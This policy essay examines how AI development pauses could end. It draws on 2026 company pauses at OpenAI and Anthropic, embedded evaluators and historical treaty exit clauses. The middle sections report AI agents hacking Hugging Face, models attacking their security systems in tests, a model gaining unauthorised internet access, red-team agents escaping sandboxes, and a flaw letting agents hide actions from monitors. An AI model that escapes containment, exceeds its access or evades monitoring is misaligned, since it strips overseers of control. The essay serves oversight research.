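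OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue more broadly that society should limit how much smarter than people AI can become, and that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI considers perplexity, together with other tests, the most promising basis for the thresholds, and wants the criteria for passing the first one to focus on whether people can monitor a model.

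Perplexity cannot show how a model's overall ability compares with a person's, though. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next token better than humans did, long before any model was smarter than a person in most respects. Altman and Brockman also accept that applying the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. InfoCom noted that they left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

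### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would use legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally. Independent testers could block unsafe models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Two further rules resemble the ways a pause can end:

- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would have to pass before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.
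- Regulators could block the training or use of any model above a capability threshold that lacked matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

The waiting period works like a fixed end date for each new model. Finke assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months, so a rival that did not wait could erase up to 28% of that lead during a 60-day wait and up to 42% during a 90-day one. The loss could be smaller because American companies could continue research with older models, but it would recur with each new model.

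A company could break the waiting rule without a hidden data centre by letting a few researchers use the new model for forbidden work and describing the work as something else, so evaluators inside the company are especially important. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that companies have not given these evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that anyone could write risk-report requirements that are hard for companies to game, and accuses Anthropic of having written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another that it actually uses.

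The blocking power is a lifting condition applied to one model at a time. As with other technical tests, a model might fool the testers. Amodei's position on liability offers some protection against this, because he wants companies to remain responsible for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they have complied with the new law. A company would then have a reason to investigate a model that passed the tests but still seemed suspicious.

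An American law could not stop secret training by a Chinese company. Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips. If a foreign project still caught up, regulators would have to choose between allowing models they considered unsafe and letting the other country move ahead.

### Whether the parties should have to prove compliance

An agreement could require proof, before the limit rises, that nobody has trained in secret. Otherwise, Aldova might meet every safety condition and resume training, only to find that Brenia was already ahead. Inspectors would need separate evidence for this because, as Finke notes, the methods for checking compliance may overlap little with those for checking lifting conditions. They can't tell from a chip count whether researchers can control a more powerful model, or from a successful safety test whether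 every chip is accounted for.

A search can reduce suspicion without removing it. Suppose Aldova initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Brenia has a hidden project, and inspectors use the three checks from the earlier illustration, with no false alarms. If the checks are independent, two years without a discovery reduce the chance to about 3%. If 40% of projects are hidden from all three checks, the chance falls only to about 9% and stays there however long the search continues, so an agreement that required it to be below 5% before lifting the pause would never lift it.

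A collective requirement would also reward a party that kept training in secret. If evidence about Brenia remained unclear, the pause would continue for everyone. Aldova would have to wait longer the more it suspected Brenia, while Brenia could use the extra time to train. Brenia could even make its records confusing on purpose to prolong the pause.

The parties could instead let each country resume only if it complied itself. Once the safety conditions were met, the higher limit would apply only to declared data centres with complete records and recent inspections. Brenia couldn't keep Aldova paused by refusing inspections, though it could still use a hidden data centre.

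Before the limit rose, the agreement could also give countries a short period to declare secret models without punishment. Testers could then check whether the approved safety methods worked on those models. But if Brenia expected such an amnesty from the start, it would have less reason to obey the pause. The amnesty would therefore have to require concessions, such as giving up the hidden chips and letting the other parties study the model.

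## How AI companies began and ended their own pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily stopped some of their training in 2026, but these halts did not bind anyone else. No government has yet had to decide when to lift an AI pause.

| Pause | Dates | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first halt | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Other research and customer products |
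| OpenAI, largest run | Held until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, summer halt | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments; external cyber evaluations | Lower-risk environments |
| OpenAI, second halt | 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests using AI agents |
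| Anthropic, next model | November to January 2027 at the earliest | Pre-training of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research and product releases |

### The summer halts

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In response, OpenAI stopped all research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI then reviewed each type of work separately and let some resume under new controls.

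The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen the sealed environments where models run, attack those environments to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its then-unreleased model Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety rules call "critical". A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding it. Many Astra projects stayed on hold until OpenAI moved them to more secure environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks.

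One of the new rules works like a very small conditional pause. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

The test for restarting the largest run was much vaguer. On 18 August OpenAI said it would first study smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run ten days later because, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not say how much evidence of alignment had been enough.

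OpenAI published one encouraging result, from tests that gave models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But the restarted run was for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently. OpenAI also designed the tests, interpreted the results and decided when to resume.

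Anthropic also paused some training that summer. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the set of tasks and tools a model practises with, so a company can stop using the risky ones and keep training on the rest. An outsider who saw that the company's chips were busy could not tell from that whether it was observing such a pause.

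### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dated the incident to 2 September, which doesn't fit that count.

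The September incident happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. In August the company had described new network controls meant to stop a single compromised system from giving a model internet access. Those controls were either inadequate or not yet in place everywhere. So the first restart was probably premature, although nothing published links the incident to that run.

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. Before ending the pause, the company fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access for frontier training.

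In the statement The Tribune quoted, OpenAI said the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That standard is modest because it could be met even if there were routes that are hard to find, or routes where OpenAI relies on its monitors to notice an escape in time. Still, a test in which agents try to escape is better evidence than a checklist, and another company or an inspectorate could repeat it.

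Outsiders could verify little of this. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

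A company that pauses voluntarily breaks no promise if it waits three weeks to announce that it has restarted. In a pause agreed between states, the same delay would look like cheating, and it would use up about a fifth of the 3.7 months that Gan's main example allows for a useful finding two years into a pause.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had taken a different position earlier in the year, when it loosened its safety policy and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone"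 if Anthropic stopped training while competitors carried on (Fortune, 2026).

The company wants to use the time to protect the new model's parameters from theft and improve the model's alignment. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and begun training and running its most sensitive models on highly restricted clusters.

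None of these figures is a condition for restarting. Anthropic will delay further if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not published what level of security or alignment would satisfy it, and a company can meet a condition like that by changing its mind about how much progress is enough.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continues during the delay. In a note to his essay, Amodei acknowledged that this research would make up for some of the delay, though far from all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Researchers may find better training methods in those weeks, and the January run could then produce a stronger model than the November run would have.

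How much they might find depends on how fast the company is improving. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, a complete six-week stop would forgo as much progress as a twelve-week stop a year ago. Research that continues through the delay would likewise achieve more.

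*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. But there is some independent reason to believe in the delay. In its 26 October prospectus, filed before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently decided to delay pre-training a new model for more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even the blog's author believes that Anthropic moved something. Securities law gives no such assurance about a state laboratory or a company that doesn't sell shares.

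### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also trying out a short pause after it trains a model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training ends, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research once it has established that internal use is safe. The pause gives people time to study a new model before using it to help build the next one.

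The company calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait later. Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, eventually without people. He also proposes a legally required wait for all frontier developers, which would be at least four times as long.

The 14-day wait slows research only a little if each new model is only slightly more useful to researchers than the last. If a new model would speed up Anthropic's research by 20%, researchers who keep using the old one for 14 days lose the equivalent of 2.8 days of work at the old pace. If the new model would double their speed, they lose 14 days. The rule therefore slows research most when AI is accelerating its own development fastest, which is also when a company in a race would be most tempted to drop it.

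The exemption for safety work is hard to enforce. Studying how a new model reasons may also help a team make the next one more capable, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. An evaluator with access to internal records could compare what staff asked the model to do with what the rule permits, but would still have to judge the purpose of borderline work.

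### What rivals did and what the pauses cost

Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the reaction to Amodei's essay. Google said the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google employee Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

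These dates show that a company that paused could not expect others to wait for it. They don't show that rivals sped up because OpenAI or Anthropic had paused. Developers take months to train and test a frontier model, so Google had probably done much of the work on its November release before Anthropic's delay. Anthropic itself released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, though it was holding back the general release of some newer ones until it could detect misuse better.

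OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing that the model uses. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The lost time may matter more. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it called for common industry standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't fall behind.

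Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. He calls the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, it would lose 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead.

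All these accounts come from companies that benefit from appearing to make sacrifices. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, but Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. This forced index funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### How far the embedded evaluators have got

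In September Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to their companies. Evaluators with that access could confirm that a company had paused and check its reasons for resuming. Both companies had agreements by early December, but on very different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had brought in six staff from METR, an AI evaluator. They have company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

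METR is the only evaluator with this much access, the highest of three levels described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but, like METR, can publish freely. Those at the lowest level, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

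OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

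The fourth, Apollo Research, will send six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo gave no start date. Its access covers only agreed models, periods and claims, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unflattering.

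Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

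The narrower terms matter most for detecting secret training. An assessor who may examine only agreed models cannot tell whether the company is training another one, and an employee who knows about the other model may not be on the approved list. METR's wider access at Anthropic is better suited to detecting secret training, and its estimate of how fast the company is improving suggests that outsiders with internal data can measure whether a pause is slowing progress.

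Under both arrangements, the company still decides when to resume. If Anthropic begins pre-training in January, METR could publish a view on whether the security and alignment work justified it, but Anthropic doesn't need METR's agreement to start.

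## How past agreements allowed a restart

A state bound by a treaty needs a legal basis for resuming, unlike a company that pauses voluntarily. It can wait until the treaty expires, withdraw after giving notice, or suspend the treaty because another party has broken it.

### The legal routes out

An agreement can expire without anyone giving a reason or presenting evidence. New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. When it expired in February 2026, both countries were free to exceed its limits.

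Arms treaties with no end date usually let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The state has to give reasons, but it doesn't have to show that anyone cheated. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, it said the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, as Finke notes.

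A state that withdraws from a treaty remains bound by it during a notice period. The period is three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention, six under the Anti-Ballistic Missile and Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces treaties, and twelve under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Finke gives six months for the NPT, but its Article X requires only three. He proposes four months for an AI agreement, which would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a study he cites of 86 international agreements.

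If a treaty has no rules on leaving, general treaty law applies. Most of it is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Articles 54 and 56, a party to a treaty without an exit clause may leave only if all the others consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. China joined the convention in 1997. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.

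Article 60 covers material breach, which is either an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the victim may suspend or end the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do so if they all agree. A party acting alone can only suspend the treaty, and only if the breach specially affects it or "radically changes the position of every party". The lawyers who drafted the rule on radical change had disarmament treaties in mind. Aldova could probably use it against Brenia, because each party to a pause holds back on condition that the others do too.

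Article 60 would not free Aldova immediately. Under Article 65, a state must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If Brenia objected, the two would have to seek a peaceful settlement, for which the convention offers only non-binding conciliation.

A 1997 judgment of the International Court of Justice shows how narrow these rights can be. Hungary gave notice ending a treaty on joint dams on the Danube while Czechoslovakia was building works to divert the river on its own. The court held that Hungary had acted too early, because building the works was not unlawful and Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water five months later. By the same reasoning, secret preparations give the other parties no right to respond unless the treaty bans preparation.

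Article 62 allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform their remaining obligations. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside an AI agreement came close to overtaking its members. But drafters who had discussed that danger could hardly call it unforeseen. In the Danube case, Hungary also argued that new environmental knowledge had changed the circumstances, and the court replied that such developments were not completely unforeseen. Better training methods probably wouldn't count as unforeseen either.

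Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, so drafters can avoid most of these uncertainties by stating what counts as a breach, how long the victim must wait before responding and what it may then do.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that it was technically possible to supervise a nuclear test ban effectively. Eisenhower (1958) welcomed the result in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, and the same day the United States offered to suspend testing for a year once negotiations on a ban began. Britain made a similar offer. The talks opened on 31 October, so the moratorium started before anyone had built a monitoring network. It consisted only of separate public statements.

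Within days the Soviet Union tested twice more. Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that this relieved the United States of any obligation under its offer, but he continued the suspension "for the time being". He had a valid reason to resume testing, and nobody disputed the facts. The Soviet tests then stopped.

Confidence in monitoring soon weakened. At a meeting in late 1959, Secretary of State Christian Herter said the Geneva experts had based their judgment about detecting underground tests largely on a single explosion (State Department, *Memorandum of Meeting*). American tests in October 1958 had produced weaker seismic signals than expected, so small tests would be harder to tell from earthquakes. In December 1959 the physicist Harold Brown reported from further technical talks that foolproof detection was impossible and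 that the United States should resume testing, according to a summary in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, had already said on television that the country must not fall behind (Time, *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*).

On 29 December Eisenhower let the moratorium lapse without resuming tests. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, he declared the United States "free to resume" testing from the end of the year. He promised to announce any resumption in advance, but didn't say how far in advance. Weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. The Soviet government had said it would not test unless the Western powers did, and none of the three countries tested for the next twenty months.

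The United States had made some plans for a restart. McElroy, the defence secretary, wrote in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* that he had told his department to prepare a limited series of tests for February 1960 at the earliest and a larger one, partly overseas, by the middle of that year. He had expected to know by mid-1959 whether the talks were likely to succeed, which suggests he allowed about eight months to prepare the smaller series and a year for the larger.

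On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it set off the first explosion on 1 September. It carried out more than 40 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. President John F. Kennedy later told Americans that the preparations had been "secretly underway for many months", according to a transcript from Footage Farm's *President Kennedy on Disarmament and Testing* (1962). He accused Moscow of breaking the moratorium. That accusation is debatable, because Eisenhower had declared the moratorium expired and neither side had promised not to prepare for tests.

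Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. Atmospheric testing took much longer to resume. He announced on 2 November that preparations had begun, and on 2 March 1962 he ordered the tests. He offered to cancel them if the Soviet Union signed a workable treaty before late April, according to Westinghouse Broadcasting Company's *John F. Kennedy on resuming nuclear testing in the atmosphere* (1962). The Soviet Union did not sign, and the first American atmospheric test took place on 25 April, nearly eight months after the first Soviet test and more than five months after the Soviet series had ended.

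Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told colleagues that the underground tests had gone much more slowly than expected and produced much poorer measurements. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said that without atmospheric tests the United States could not make up for everything the Soviet Union had achieved, though he added that this did not worry Seaborg too much. The exchange is in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*.

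The United States had a legal right to restart, but for months that right was of little use because the country was not ready to use it fully. By comparison, Gan's examples allow at most two months for restarting AI training.

Kennedy concluded that the country could not risk another moratorium without inspections. The Harvard Crimson's *The President's Speech* reported that he also thought scientists could not be expected to keep preparing tests that might never happen. Keeping scientists prepared is harder for the side that means to keep its promise, because a government that has secretly decided to resume can give its scientists a date to work towards.

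The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty partly solved this problem. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so weapons scientists still had work. American military leaders supported the treaty on condition that the government ran an active underground programme, maintained strong laboratories, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly and improved its monitoring of other countries. Kennedy accepted these conditions. The United States also stopped underground tests in 1992, and the next year President Bill Clinton ordered the laboratories to be able to resume testing within two to three years.

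### The Washington treaty and Japan's notice

The naval treaties between the world wars had formal exit clauses, and one of them allowed a limited response to a suspected danger. The Washington treaty, reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited capital ships (battleships and similar large warships). It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches in calibre. The parties agreed to scrap many existing ships and, with a few exceptions, to start no new capital ships for ten years.

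The treaty did not provide for inspections. Each government had to tell the others when it started building a replacement ship and how large that ship would be.

The treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936. Any party could end it then or later by giving two years' notice, without offering a reason. One notice ended the treaty for everyone, so no state would remain bound while a rival was free to build. All the parties had to meet within a year of the notice. A large battleship took about four years to build, so two years' notice gave the others time to design new ships and seek a new agreement, but not to finish a ship.

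Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest possible date. In the notice, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), Japan accused nobody of cheating. Its ambassador explained in an accompanying message that Japan objected to the unequal tonnage limits (Saito, in *Note Verbale*). The US secretary of state regretted the decision but accepted that any nation has the right not to renew a treaty (Hull, 1934, in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*). Finke writes that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, but less than thirteen years had passed since the signing.

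### The escalator clause

Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement treaty in London in March 1936. It no longer limited each navy's total tonnage, and Japan and Italy had not signed it, as the chief American delegate told the Senate (Davis (1936), *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). It kept the limit of 35,000 tons per battleship, but the parties knew that Japan, now free of the old limits, might build bigger ones, so they agreed in advance how they could respond (treaty text in NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*).

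One response was automatic. Article 4 lowered the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14, but the maximum would return to 16 if any signatory of the Washington treaty had not agreed to the change by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Japan declined on 27 March (Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, 1937), so the higher limit applied without anyone having to prove that Japan was making larger guns.

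Article 25, known as the escalator clause, was more flexible. It applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits. A party that wanted to respond had to tell the others exactly how far it meant to exceed the limits and why. They would then consult for three months and try to keep any departures from the limits small. If they couldn't agree, each could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required.

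By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building such ships. On 5 February the three governments asked Japan for explicit assurances that the reports were false. If Japan gave none, they would resume their "liberty of action", as the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard (1938)). Britain warned in its note that the reports would otherwise "be deemed to be authentic", as quoted by ibiblio. Japan replied a week later that it could provide neither the information nor the assurances, and it refused to discuss future limits (Hansard).

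Japan's ambassador in London then asked privately what would satisfy the three governments. British officials suggested a statement that Japan was not building or planning ships outside the limits while the treaty lasted, maximum figures for tonnage and guns, and a warning before any change. They didn't insist on publishing the figures and saw no objection to giving Japan similar information in return. Johnson, the senior American diplomat at the London embassy, reported all this to Washington. Japan could easily have ended the matter if it was keeping to the limits, but it gave no assurances.

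The three governments still lacked proof. The French counsellor in London said his government had been unable to establish with certainty that Japan was building the ships. On 8 March Hull (1938) told the embassy that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship above the limits, and called this a serious objection to using Article 25. The United States could, however, show that Japan's refusal to give information affected American security.

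Hull thought Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances, would be legally safer. But that article only let a party change its building programme for the year, within the limits on individual ships. A few days later the United States agreed to use Article 25 if the others wanted to. Hull proposed stating that Japan's refusal left them "no alternative" but to accept the reports. According to Papers Past's *Naval Force*, Britain used much the same reasoning when it and the United States published their notes on 1 April. Japanese naval circles defended the silence by saying that a weaker navy needs secrecy.

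The parties then disagreed about how far to go. Hull wanted no limit on the size or guns of American battleships. France said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that. Britain wanted a lower limit than the parties finally accepted, and in 1937 its officials had feared that using the clause would bring down the whole treaty system (State Department).

On 30 June, three months after the notes, the three governments agreed to raise the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and keep the maximum gun calibre at 16 inches. Britain said it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard). Germany accepted the new limit the same day under a separate agreement with Britain, and Italy joined in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

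The suspicion was correct. Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in secret in 1937. It displaced 65,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Heaven Number One*. This broke no treaty, because Japan had not signed the 1936 treaty and no other treaty it had signed still limited its battleships. The others had guessed that Japan's new battleships were too large, but not by how much. In October 1942 US naval intelligence still put them at 35,000 tons, with 16-inch guns, according to NavWeaps.

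The escalator clause released Britain and the United States from the old battleship limit less than five months after they first asked Japan for assurances. That speed was useful only because battleships took years to build. *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, and the first American battleship designed for the new limit followed in February 1943.

### Withdrawal from the INF Treaty and the NPT

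The INF Treaty banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2013, American officials first told Moscow that they suspected a new Russian cruise missile violated the treaty, and they made the accusation public in July 2014. Russia first said it didn't know which missile they meant, then claimed that the missile's range was below 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania.

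The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the commission that handled disputes could not impose a decision. The United States tried negotiation and sanctions while Russia began deploying the missile. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its obligations over the alleged material breach and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. It withdrew on 2 August and tested a previously banned type of missile sixteen days later. The withdrawal came five years after the public accusation, and all but six months of that time passed before the formal notice.

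After inspectors discovered that its plutonium declaration was false, North Korea used the NPT's withdrawal clause to escape the consequences. It gave three months' notice in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before the notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it revived the old notice and declared that it would be free of the treaty the next day, treating the notice period as having one day left. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many governments consider the withdrawal invalid, and successive NPT conferences have left North Korea's status unresolved.

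A withdrawal clause can help a state that cheats. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a departing state to explain its decision to the UN Security Council, but the state doesn't need the Council's approval and may leave with equipment and knowledge that it gained as a member.

### Snapback in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the limits, but Russia or China could veto any new resolution in the Security Council. The negotiators therefore agreed on a mechanism called snapback. A party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member, including the accuser, could veto that vote.

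Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, but most Council members refused to recognise the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the mechanism expired. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time.

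Iran, Russia and China called the procedure invalid, saying the Europeans had not met their own obligations. Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the penalty but could not make Russia and China enforce it.

### What the drafters chose

These exits differ in how long a state had to wait, what it had to show, what it could then do, and what happened if others objected.

| Exit | Notice | Proof required | Permitted response | If the parties disagree |
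|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium after 1959 | Announcement of any length | None | Full resumption | Each government decides for itself |
| Washington treaty | Two years | None | All limits end for all parties | The treaty ends anyway |
| 1936 treaty, gun limit | By 1 April 1937 | A signatory of the Washington treaty has not agreed | 16-inch guns instead of 14-inch | The higher limit applies |
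| 1936 treaty, escalator clause | Three months | A ship above the limits; in practice, reports and a refusal to answer | As much as security requires; agreed at 45,000 tons | Each party may exceed the limits |
| INF Treaty | Six months | Extraordinary events, as the state judges them | Full withdrawal | The state may leave anyway |
| NPT | Three months | Extraordinary events, as the state judges them | Full withdrawal | Its status stays in dispute |
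| Iran snapback | 30 days | A participant's notice of serious violation | UN sanctions return | Sanctions return unless the Council votes otherwise |

Most of the delay came before anyone gave formal notice. Britain, France and Germany waited about six years to use a procedure that took 30 days, and a shorter notice period in the INF Treaty would have cut only a few months from a five-year process. The process was faster in 1938, partly because the three naval powers asked a specific question and said in advance what a refusal would mean. Britain also had to settle a building programme that year. An expiry date can force a decision too. The approaching end of the snapback mechanism did so in 2025, but by then Iran had been exceeding its limits for years.

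A low standard of proof makes a false alarm more likely. The correct inference about Japan's battleships in 1938 resembles the mistaken one about Iraq in 2002, when Iraq had no banned weapons but could not show what had become of its old ones. The 1938 inference was more reasonable because Japan had refused to answer a question it could have answered confidentially. A mistake would also have been less dangerous, because it would have led to some oversized battleships instead of an invasion.

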